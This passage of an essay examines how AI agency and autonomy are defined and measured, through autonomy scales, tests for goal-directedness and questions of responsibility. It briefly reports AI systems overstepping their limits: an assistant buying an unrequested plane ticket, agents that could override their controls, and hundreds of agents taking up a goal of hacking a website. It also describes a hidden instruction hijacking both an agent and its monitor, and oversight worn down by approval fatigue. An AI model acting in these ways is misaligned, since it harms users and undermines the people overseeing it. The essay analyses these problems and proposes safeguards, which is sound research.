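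Shavit and colleagues suggest giving users a ledger of everything an agent has done. They describe this as a lighter-touch method than approval, because it shows people many more actions without slowing the agent much, and they add that actions reviewed only afterwards should be easier to reverse. Someone who reads the ledger the next morning is supervising the agent, but hardly directly. A sensible test for direct supervision is whether the person can step in before an action takes effect. By that test, the user who discovered the plane ticket to Japan too late for a refund was not supervising directly, while a developer who checks a batch of edits before they reach customers is, even if the agent made the edits an hour earlier.

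An automatic monitor is a second AI system that reviews the agent's reasoning and actions. If it can block a command before the command runs, its supervision is direct but not human. An agent whose every command passes through such a monitor is heavily supervised under the paper's definition of agenticness, but may be entirely unsupervised under its description of independent execution. The word "human" suits the paper's purpose better, because Shavit and colleagues want at least one person, company or other legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, and a monitor is none of these. The monitor may also fail along with the agent, since they point out that a malicious instruction hidden in a text could hijack the agent and then hijack the monitor when it reads the same text.

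One can also treat the agent and its monitor as a single system and consider how much human supervision it needs. A good monitor then makes the system more agentic, since people can safely leave it alone for longer.

### The six levels of driving

People ranked machines by how much human control they need long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, a 2026 framework for sorting companies' agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines. The white paper's example of independent execution, a level 3 car, comes from a scale maintained by SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers). The current version of that scale is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), and a one-page chart from SAE International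 (2021) shows what the person in the driver's seat must do at each level.

| Level | Name | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Drive; the car at most gives warnings and momentary help |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Supervise constantly while the car steers or controls its speed |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Supervise constantly while the car does both |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Take over when the car requests it |
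| 4 | High driving automation | Nothing, as long as the car is in conditions it can handle |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Nothing, in any conditions |

The most important step is from level 2 to level 3, where the car takes over the whole task of driving, including watching the road. The step from level 4 to level 5 expands where the car can drive, which would count as environmental complexity under the 2023 definition, but the person has nothing to do at either level. So even this well-established scale combines supervision with environmental complexity.

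SAE International assigns a level of driving automation to the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels during a single trip. The level depends on the role the design assigns to the person, whatever the person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is still the driver, and is neglecting the job. Similarly, a level 2 feature does not become level 4 when its user falls asleep. The level records a requirement, much as an approval setting does, although engineers presumably choose that requirement by judging how much help the car needs.

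### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) apply the same idea to agents built on language models. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they call it a design decision separate from the agent's capability. To illustrate this, they change only the user's role and keep the same model, tools, computer and user request, which is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

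- At level 1 the user is an operator. She plans and does the research herself, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when she wants it to.
- At level 2 she is a collaborator. She edits the agent's plan, keeps the data analysis for herself, hands over the reading, and can take control of the agent's part at any time.
- At level 3 she is a consultant. The agent leads, and checks with her about which literature to explore. She can comment and request changes but cannot take over.
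- At level 4 she is an approver. The agent contacts her only when it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches an action that she has said requires her consent.
- At level 5 she is an observer. She can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, and has no other influence.

The coding agent would be near level 5 in its second run. Its first run is harder to place, because an approver in this scheme deals only with occasional obstacles, while the developer had to respond forty times. But Feng and colleagues say that a capable agent has a low level of autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

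They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator, but does thousands of sums in the background without supervision, has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping for feedback has low autonomy and high agency. The 2023 definition combines much of what they separate, since "agenticness" covers both what a system can accomplish and how much supervision it has.

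Feng and colleagues also differ in allowing the user to be an AI. If a chatbot passes a patient's question to a specialised medical agent, the chatbot is that agent's user. A medical agent that consulted the chatbot at every step would have little autonomy on their scale, even if no human saw the exchange.

To find an agent's level, they propose an "assisted evaluation." The evaluator sets a pass mark, *T*, and first lets the agent attempt the tasks alone. If it reaches *T*, it is at level 5. If not, the evaluator allows the kind of help an approver would give, then the kind a consultant would give, and so on until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. This solves the problem of the agent that fixes 70 bugs alone and 95 with help, because its level now depends explicitly on *T*.

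But an assisted evaluation measures how much supervision an agent needs, while Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how the agent is designed. For example, designers might build a level 3 agent, whose user acts as a consultant, to ask her when she is available and make a sensible guess when she is not. That agent might pass the evaluation without help and be rated level 5, which Feng and colleagues describe as giving the user no means of involvement. They are right that an agent's designed autonomy is separate from its capability, but the level their test assigns also depends on capability.

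A single level can also hide how an agent treats different actions. Many people would let a coding agent read files freely, require approval before it deletes anything, and bar it from the customer database. That agent is at several levels at once. Bradshaw and colleagues raised this kind of objection to older scales, quoting a US Defense Science Board task force, which noted that a mission consists of many functions and that humans and computers may divide the work differently in each. The task force recommended that the Department of Defense give up debating definitions of levels. That seems too strong for a company that only wants to explain to customers when its agent will ask them something, but the objection is a good reason to assign levels to kinds of action instead of to whole agents.

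*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* nevertheless adopts the five levels for whole agents, with stricter controls at higher levels. Feng and colleagues' own example shows why this could mislead. An agent that can earn money entirely on its own and one that first needs a single click of approval are at different levels, but the risks are much the same if the user will simply click. Lassiter and Bent list the five roles beside two other scales of autonomy. One is based on the role the AI plays, and the other, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, is based on how well it performs tasks without help.

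### The Hugging Face levels and the case against full autonomy

A third way to rank agents is by how much the model controls what the program does. Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, published such a scale, which *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) adapts.

| Name | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next |
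| Router | Which of the paths written by a programmer to follow |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what details |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

The agent that found and summarised a 1990s paper is a multi-step agent, because it chose its own steps but used only tools that the scaffold supplied. The coding agent writes and runs new code, so it is at the top of the table in both runs, with or without approvals. But Mitchell and colleagues also describe full autonomy as the ability to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". A rule that someone must approve every command is surely a constraint, so by that description the first run was only semi-autonomous.

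Their case against the top level begins with fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, which they drew from a survey of products, research and news about agents. For each value, they considered how the benefits and risks change as people give up more control, and found that many of the risks grow. For example, one error in a long chain of actions leads to others, and an agent with access to more systems can leak more information. At the first four levels, developers still control what code an agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that can write its own code may create security breaches nobody foresaw, or override the controls altogether. Mitchell and colleagues compare this with a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and it took people checking one warning system against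 another to discover the error. They conclude that full autonomy has many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit.

This is a better argument for caution at every level of autonomy than for a ban at one level. They also find that some benefits, such as assistance and the relevance of results, grow with autonomy. Their analysis relies on published descriptions of agents, not on accident rates. The line they draw at new code also doesn't correspond very closely to danger. The assistant that bought the plane ticket is a multi-step agent because it needed only a purchasing tool, while a program that writes and runs code on an isolated computer is at the top level but can do little harm.

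Some people who favour full autonomy hope that artificial general intelligence, which some expect to be fully autonomous, could help with climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone builds it, humans should keep some control over it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, a 2026 argument for giving users' agents wider access to online services, gives a different reply. It accepts that the dangers are genuine, but points out that an agent can act within a scope its principal has delegated, with authenticated credentials and a legal duty of loyalty to that principal. Such an agent might need no approval for individual actions and still have firm limits. A spending cap of fifty dollars would have stopped the plane ticket without anyone watching. An agent can still do damage within its scope, but limits of this kind offer an option between constant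 approval and no control.

Part of the disagreement is over what "fully autonomous" means. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) also opposes full autonomy, but uses the term for AI that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. The coding agent does not meet this definition in either run, because the developer gave it the goal. Shavit and colleagues likewise set aside "fully-autonomous systems that set their own goals". Feng and colleagues would call an agent fully autonomous even if it followed a human's instructions exactly, provided the human could only watch it or switch it off.

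Two of the same authors raise a more serious difficulty for the alternative, semi-autonomous agents under human control. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one request after another stop paying attention. Over the longer term, people who let a system do their work may lose the skills they would need to spot its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983, observing that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures.

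Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that people may not adapt to supervising agents as they did to search engines, because judging a page of search results is much easier than following a long plan while an agent carries it out. They also doubt that better-aligned systems, which more reliably do what people want, will make oversight unnecessary. That would take advances nobody has yet demonstrated, they argue, and a common way to align models is to train them on human approval, which is a poor guide when the people approving are tired. Some of their evidence is early, including self-reports from programmers, but it is hard to dispute that a company that counts every approval as an act of supervision will think its agents are under more control than they are.

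### Does the definition reward removing oversight?

If less supervision makes a system more agentic, and companies compete to build agentic systems, the 2023 definition could make removing oversight look like progress. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, make a similar complaint about the field as a whole. They object to an "autonomy-first" mindset and want to measure progress by how well systems work with people. They express the value of an agent system as

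U = V × S − C_h − C_e

where V is the value of a completed task, S is the success rate, C_h is the cost of human involvement and C_e is the cost of errors. The best amount of human involvement is whatever makes U largest.

Suppose a repaired bug is worth 100 dollars. An agent working alone succeeds 80 per cent of the time and causes 30 dollars of damage on average, so U is 80 − 0 − 30 = 50. With a reviewer who costs 20 dollars, it succeeds 95 per cent of the time and causes 5 dollars of damage, so U is 95 − 20 − 5 = 70, and the reviewer is worth having. If a better model working alone succeeds 97 per cent of the time and causes 3 dollars of damage, U is 94. The same reviewer would then lower U to 78, even if the success rate rose to 99 per cent and the damage fell to 1 dollar. Zou and colleagues accept that the best amount of human involvement will fall as models improve, but they object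 to removing people too early.

People usually defend a scale or definition by saying that it describes systems without recommending them. One of SAE International's principles for its driving levels is that they should be "descriptive and informative rather than normative", and Feng and colleagues write that "more autonomy does not simply mean a better agent". Shavit and colleagues are a little less neutral. They suggest that more agentic systems may often be more beneficial, provided that their makers design them safely and people follow suitable practices. But they decline to say whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and one of their seven practices is to require human approval for important actions, which suggests that they don't think less oversight is always better.

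This defence is sound, though it won't stop companies from advertising a high degree of agenticness as a selling point. There is a stronger answer if supervision means the supervision an agent needs. A company then can't make its coding agent more agentic by deleting the approval prompts. It can only do so by making the agent more reliable, which almost anyone would consider progress. The objection succeeds against the other two readings, on which deleting the prompts, or no longer reading them, is enough to make the agent more agentic.

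How much supervision an agent needs is harder to observe, and companies may be tempted to infer it from how users behave. A 99 per cent approval rate may mean that the agent hardly needs its users, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that approval rates can also stay high because users have stopped checking. They add that a system trained on those approvals may learn to produce confident summaries that users approve without scrutiny. One of their proposed remedies is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the overseer catches them. If she misses them, her approvals are not evidence that the agent could have managed without her.

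## What it takes for a system to have a goal

Shavit and colleagues assume that one can model an agentic AI system as having goals, such as following its instructions. But a system's instructions don't always predict what it will do. The assistant that bought a plane ticket to Japan had been told to buy baking supplies. The white paper defines user-alignment as a system's propensity to follow the goals its user specifies, which makes sense only if a system can pursue something else. So a system's goal can't simply be whatever its user typed, and anyone applying the definition needs another way to find out what the goal is, or whether the system has one.

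### Dennett's intentional stance

Most of the technical work on this question starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described several ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, one predicts a chess program's next move from the electrical state of its chips. In the design stance, one predicts it from what the programmers built each part to do. In the intentional stance, one supposes that the program wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and so expects it to capture an undefended queen. The intentional stance is by far the quickest of the three, and it works for people who know nothing about chips or programming.

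Dennett defined an intentional system, one that has beliefs and desires, as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" (quoted in List, 2026, *Can AI systems have free will?*). The word "usefully" excludes Shoham's cooperative light switch.

Levine (2026), in the survey *Math for AI safety*, argues that AI agents have goals, though calculators and compilers do not. Some people object that no software has goals and that only its human operator does. Levine points out that when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

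Levine also stresses that goals predict behaviour only in combination with beliefs. A pizza delivery drone will set a pizza down in traffic if its map mislabels a highway as the customer's address. The plane ticket may be a similar case. The assistant may have been pursuing something other than baking supplies, or it may have been pursuing baking supplies and represented Japan as the place to get them. A single purchase fits both explanations, so one would have to see what the assistant does with other orders to choose between them.

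List thinks that Dennett's definition, taken literally, makes agency depend too much on the observer. He prefers to treat the usefulness of the intentional stance as evidence that a system really is an agent, much as a doctor treats a rash as evidence of measles. Either view leads to the same test for whether a purchasing assistant needs a spending limit, which is how well goals explain its behaviour. The views differ on whether an observer could predict a system's behaviour perfectly well and still be wrong about whether it is an agent.

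### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. The observer prepares two families of explanations. A device explanation is a rule that states directly which output follows which input. An agent explanation names a goal and supposes that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it, with occasional mistakes. The observer then works out how probable each family makes the behaviour she saw, averaging over all the explanations in the family. If she starts with even odds, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

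P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the behaviour under the agent family and M_d is its probability under the device family.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent family had four possible goals, one for each balloon. A device could react only to what was directly in front of it and to its own last move, which still allows more than 10^14 different rules. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation. A number lower by 1 means the behaviour is about 2.7 times as probable under that explanation.

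| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

After the direct trip to the magenta balloon, the odds are about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. After the clumsy trip to the blue balloon, they are almost 100,000 to 1, because that balloon was hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would hardly ever have got there. So a system can look like an agent even if it pursues its goal badly. This fits the word "pursue" better than "achieve", the word used in the 2023 definition.

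The same reasoning applies to everyday objects. Newton's laws directly predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, while supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground would leave the parabola unexplained. AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the Go program that proposes moves, is easier to describe by its goal. "It wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal, while a mechanical description would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. Orseau and colleagues follow Dennett in treating the thermostat as a borderline case, because the mechanical description "heat when it is too cold" and the goal description "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

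Whether a system looks like an agent depends on which explanations the observer allows. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. When the agent family allowed only a single fixed goal, it scored 92.1, worse than the device family's 64.5, so the triangle looked like a device. When the agent family allowed occasional changes of goal, its score for the same path improved to 30.3, and the triangle looked very much like an agent.

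A further difficulty arises if a device can be any program, because it can then be a program that contains a goal and a planner. Describing an agent as a device then never takes much more than the length of the planner, however impressive the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting the time a program takes to run, which would penalise such programs.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

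Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that the calculation above may mistake a lucky fit for a goal, because it considers only what a system actually does. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water. They add that the method struggles when a system has very few possible behaviours, because the description of a single choice between left and right is already too short for any goal to shorten. They propose defining an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

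The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it meant to with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it sets off to the left, the chance is 0.30.

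Suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only one time in ten, and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. The chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. It will also start going left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four. A clockwork mouse that always runs right does as well as the real one in the original set-up, with a chance of 0.70, but it keeps running right whatever the experimenter changes.

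The method can also identify what the mouse values. The experimenter makes cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up, then changes the ice again. If the mouse still adjusts its behavior, it values being in a particular square for its own sake; otherwise, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under a set of assumptions, a series of such experiments correctly identifies which parts of a system are decisions and which are goals. One assumption is that every agent always chooses the best available policy, which real systems often don't do.

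### A thermostat, a script and a language model

Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by imagining that someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so the room keeps getting colder. The thermostat fails the test, although it met Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent. But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, and that simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from that process.

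A fixed script for the earlier literature search would fail in the same way. Suppose it runs one prepared query and saves a copy of the top result. If an engineer reverses the search tool's ranking so that the best match comes last, the script will save the worst match. Adding a note about the change to its input makes no difference, because the script has no code for reading notes. The programmer would rewrite the script, so the script and programmer together pass.

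A language model in an agent loop would probably pass on its own. If the scaffold's description of the search tool includes the reversed order, a competent model will open the last result. Even without that information, the useless top result would become part of the prompt, and the model could try another, as it did when the first paper it opened was too recent.

Kenton and colleagues say that most systems trained by trial and error are not agents once training has finished, because their policies are then frozen. A language model's weights are also normally frozen while it works. The reversed search tool changes the model's policy if "policy" means how it chooses results after reading the tool descriptions, but it changes only the prompt if "policy" means the entire function from prompts to outputs.

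The narrower reading is more sensible, because the broader one would also disqualify people. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents and note that it is easy to tell a human, in ordinary language, that her actions now have different consequences. But one could also describe her brain as a fixed function from everything she has ever heard to what she does next. The model differs from the thermostat because information about the change can reach the model and alter what it does.

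*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, by Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) at IBM, turns the test into a scale. They define "functional agency" as the ability to generate actions towards an objective, to represent how actions lead to outcomes, and to adapt when that relationship changes. In their comparison, the thermostat does not adapt. A language model has "contextual" adaptation, since it adjusts to the conversation without changing its parameters, and humans can also revise how they learn. They rate the language model low on representing outcomes because, they say, it works with correlations between prompts and responses. That rating is for a model by itself. When the model runs in a loop, its prompt includes the results of its own actions, and they argue that such interaction can give a whole system more agency than its parts have.

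Kenton's test makes the word "adaptably" in the 2023 definition more precise. Shavit and colleagues don't explain what sort of novelty a system must cope with, or what counts as coping. Under the test, novelty is a change in what the system's actions bring about, and coping means switching to actions that serve the same goal under the new conditions. The test concerns what a system would do if such a change happened, so a system in a perfectly predictable setting can pass without ever encountering one. The greenhouse controller that learns when to open its vents passes while it keeps learning, but fails if an engineer freezes its settings, even if the temperature stays just as steady.

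This covers only part of what Shavit and colleagues mean by adaptability. Their example is a customer-service representative who handles a request nobody foresaw, and such a request may not change the effects of anything she does. They also treat adaptability as a matter of degree, while a system either passes Kenton's test or fails it. The test could be graded by counting how many kinds of change a system adjusts to, but someone would have to choose which kinds to count.

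### How much a goal helps to predict behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to Dennett's criterion and measure how much better one can predict a system by supposing that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. They represent the goal as a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it would be for a system with that goal. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

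MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( ln π\*(d | s) − ln (1/n) ) ]

- π is how the system actually behaves.
- π\* is a prediction of how a system with goal U would behave at a given level of skill. For each level, it is the most random behaviour that earns that much utility on average, so it builds in no assumptions beyond the goal and the skill.
- ln π\*(d | s) is the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the action d the system took, given the information s it had. It is close to zero if the prediction was confident and correct.
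- ln (1/n) is the same quantity for a blind guess among n possible actions.
- Σ adds up the differences over all the system's decisions, and E_π averages over its actual behaviour.
- "max" means that one uses whichever level of skill predicts best.

In the paper's worked example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction also gives the mouse an 80 per cent chance of going towards the cheese, so the average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A blind guess between two directions scores ln ½ = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness with respect to cheese. The same calculation for other mice gives the following:

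| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because consistently avoiding it is not accidental either. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a mouse that avoids the cheese a negative score.

The measure has some desirable properties. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. Harder goals also tend to produce higher scores. In an experiment on a grid with a cliff along one edge, a system that behaved optimally scored 37.8 when the goal was one square and 18.9 when it was four squares, because more ways of behaving do well when the target is large. This gives some support to the 2023 definition's emphasis on complex goals,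 since success at an easy goal is weak evidence that a system was pursuing it.

MacDermott and colleagues consider their measure better than Kenton's test, partly because it gives a degree instead of a yes or no. They also object that Kenton's test depends on which variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, the modeller labels as "mechanisms". A modeller can draw essentially the same diagram of the mouse with or without those labels, but the test finds an agent only in the version with them.

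Kenton's test is better at detecting when behaviour fits a goal by accident, though. A clockwork mouse that always runs right gets the maximum MEG of 0.69 if the cheese is nearly always on the right, but zero if the cheese is on either side equally often. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the observed conditions, so it can show that the mouse isn't pursuing the cheese only if those conditions vary enough. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that experiments like Kenton's might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour.

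They also warn against applying the measure to a language model's own text. If a system always responds to the same input in the same way, one can invent a utility function that rewards exactly those responses, and the system will look perfectly goal-directed. One has to measure the model against something beyond its output, such as whether the bug is gone or the right paper is in the file.

### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

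All these methods require someone to make choices in advance, such as which explanations to compare or which variables to include. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that such choices are unavoidable. They start from an account, developed largely by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, in which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each of these properties depends on a choice.

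The boundary between a system and its surroundings can be drawn in different places. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, where the stick could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, the boundary could go around a whole neural network or only its last few layers. Some quantities that researchers care about, including which behaviour is optimal, depend on where the boundary is drawn.

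**The source of action.** A bird is the source of its wings' flapping, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Making this distinction formally requires a causal model, and the answer can change with the variables in the model. Abel and colleagues take this premise from Kenton and colleagues, who accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on those variables.

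One can describe anything that produces outputs as pursuing a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of doing so, and a rock might have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. The same problem arises in mathematics, because if a goal assigns zero value to every outcome, any behaviour is optimal for it. Dismissing such goals as meaningless requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or Dennett's criterion of usefulness.

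A program that always gives the same output for the same input counts as adaptive if adapting means changing its output when the input changes, but not if it means changing the rule that produces the output. The frozen language model raised this problem.

Abel and colleagues call a set of these four choices a reference frame. Since agency requires all four properties, they conclude that any measurement of agency has to be relative to a frame.

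The premises are more convincing than a conclusion about every system. The premise about the source of action is only that two plausible models conflict in some cases, and the one about adaptation covers only "many" systems. Some systems could therefore count as agents in every frame anyone would seriously use, and a person choosing lunch is a good candidate. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a precise definition of frames and a formal proof to later work.

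Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their argument needs. Speed depends on a frame of reference too, but a court that fines a driver doesn't consider it arbitrary to measure her speed relative to the road, and once the court has chosen that frame, her speed is a matter of fact. Some frames for agency are likewise better than others for a given purpose. Abel and colleagues suggest that one might choose the frame that predicts or explains best, which would bring their view close to List's. Kenton and colleagues offer more practical advice: use variables that one cares about and knows how to measure and change.

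Under the 2023 definition, a claim about a system's goals should state its frame, including what counts as part of the system. The model inside the literature-search agent only produces text, while the model and scaffold together find papers and save files. A company that asks whether its purchasing assistant pursues the right goal should count everything that can spend money as part of the system, including the scaffold and its payment tool.

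### More demanding philosophical views

Many philosophers would say that none of these tests is sufficient. *Active Inference*, a 2026 paper on describing agency in AI systems, summarises a common view that agency is the capacity for intentional, rational and explainable action. The action must be based on mental states such as beliefs and desires, follow rationally from them, and be caused by them. The causal condition is stricter than Dennett's, because a map of someone's supposed desires could predict her behaviour very well even if nothing inside her corresponded to it.

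Other views require freedom. On List's account, a system has free will if it acts on intentional states such as beliefs and desires, has more than one course of action open to it, and does what it does because of those states. He thinks an AI system could meet all three conditions, because he judges them by how we best explain the system and doesn't require its algorithm to be unpredictable. The philosopher Helen Steward is stricter. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) explains that she considers agency itself incompatible with determinism, the view that earlier events completely fix later ones. She thinks most animals, if not all, have agency, but a program whose every step follows from the one before would presumably lack it.

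Still others require an agent to set its own standards. Barandiaran and his colleagues hold that an agent has norms that regulate its dealings with its environment, such as a living thing's need to keep itself fed. Philosophers also often tie agency to autonomy. *Active Inference* notes that the traditions of Kant and Mill understand autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons one has chosen for oneself. Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy in means from autonomy in ends. A coding agent that decides how to fix a reported bug has autonomy in means, but it would have autonomy in ends only if it decided for itself what was worth doing.

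Shavit and colleagues don't argue against any of these views, but they have practical reasons to leave them out of their definition. The systems they write about pursue goals that humans define, so requiring self-given norms would exclude nearly everything the white paper is meant to cover. If the definition required genuine beliefs, nobody could apply the practices until philosophers agreed on what a belief is. A plane ticket bought by an assistant also costs the user the same whether or not the assistant has beliefs. For their purpose, it is enough that treating the system as having a goal helps people predict what it will do.

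The definition is not enough to determine whether an AI system deserves blame or gratitude. It also doesn't distinguish systems that pursue the goals they are given from systems that choose their own. Suppose a purchasing assistant that used to fill orders begins deciding for itself what the company ought to want. Most managers would want to know about this change, but if the assistant is as capable and independent as before, its agenticness need not change. The white paper sets such systems aside instead of giving them a higher score.

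### Who answers for what an agent does

A different objection is that talk of AI agency conceals the people involved. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who write on the ethics of computing, argued in 2017 that calling machines autonomous leads the public to credit them with something like human autonomy. They called a related fault "sociotechnical blindness", the failure to see the essential part humans play at every stage of designing and deploying an AI system. Daniel Leufer, a digital-rights researcher, lists the claim that AI has agency among common myths about AI. On this view, "the assistant bought a plane ticket" is misleading, and it would be better to say that a company released a purchasing program with no approval step and a customer gave it her card details.

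The thermostat supports the objection to some extent. Under Kenton's test, it becomes an agent only when its designers are included, so its apparent purpose comes from them. The word "agent" can also mislead by suggesting a legal relationship that doesn't exist. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes the standard American definition, under which agency arises when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent must also act only for the principal's benefit. Software doesn't meet this definition because it doesn't agree to anything. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) likewise notes that computer scientists define agency differently from lawyers and economists.

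A system can have a goal without being answerable for pursuing it. A dog that steals a sausage is pursuing a goal by any of the tests above, but its owner is the one who pays for the sausage. Shavit and colleagues likewise insist that a person or company must be accountable for the harm an agent does. They mention more radical proposals, such as making agents legal persons with compulsory insurance, and treat them as other attempts to give somebody a reason to prevent harm.

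Describing a system as goal-directed can even help to assign responsibility. An operator who knows that her assistant will look for ways around a blocked purchase has less excuse for letting it use a credit card unsupervised. If she could describe it only as a program that had "malfunctioned", it would be harder to establish what she should have foreseen.

Even when a human must answer for what an agent does, it can be unclear which human. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes medical diagnoses. More of the responsibility may fall on the doctor if a hospital uses it, and more on the company if a company sells it as a personal diagnostic app. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent's goal comes from another AI agent. Levine reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face's site after another AI agent supplied it. No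 human chose that goal, so responsibility has to rest on what the people who built, deployed and ran the agents did or failed to do.

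## Other lists of what makes a system agentic

The question of who is responsible for an AI system also motivated an earlier list. Six months before the white paper, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, disputed Johnson and Verdicchio's claim that the humans who design computer systems control how those systems behave. Chan and colleagues think this is often untrue of systems that learn. They agree that people remain responsible, just as an employer is liable for negligently hiring someone who then causes harm. But they argue that anyone who dismisses AI agency as a myth will fail to notice when people hand their decisions over to machines.

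### Delegating a task without saying how

Chan and colleagues, like the white paper, treat agency as a matter of degree and draw no line between agents and other systems. They name four characteristics that they say increase a system's agency, particularly in combination.

- **Underspecification** is how far the system can accomplish a goal without anyone specifying how.
- **Directness of impact** is how far its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
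- **Goal-directedness** is how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning** is how far its makers designed or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to make predictions about the distant future.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the results, reads the papers, follows up their bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic. They say that WebGPT, a language model that could browse the web, could already do some of this in 2023. They add that the user would not need to specify, or even be able to specify, which papers were relevant. This would save her time, but she would no longer control what goes into the review.

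Chan and colleagues connect their list to principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when a principal delegates a task to an agent. For example, a homeowner asks an estate agent to sell her house but doesn't tell him how, which is underspecification. He deals with buyers himself, which is directness of impact, and the sale may take months of connected decisions, which is long-term planning. He also knows more about the market than she does and wants something slightly different. If his commission is 1 per cent, holding out for an extra $10,000 earns him only $100, so he may urge her to accept an early offer. The four characteristics measure how much room an agent has to act on this difference in aims, not the difference itself.

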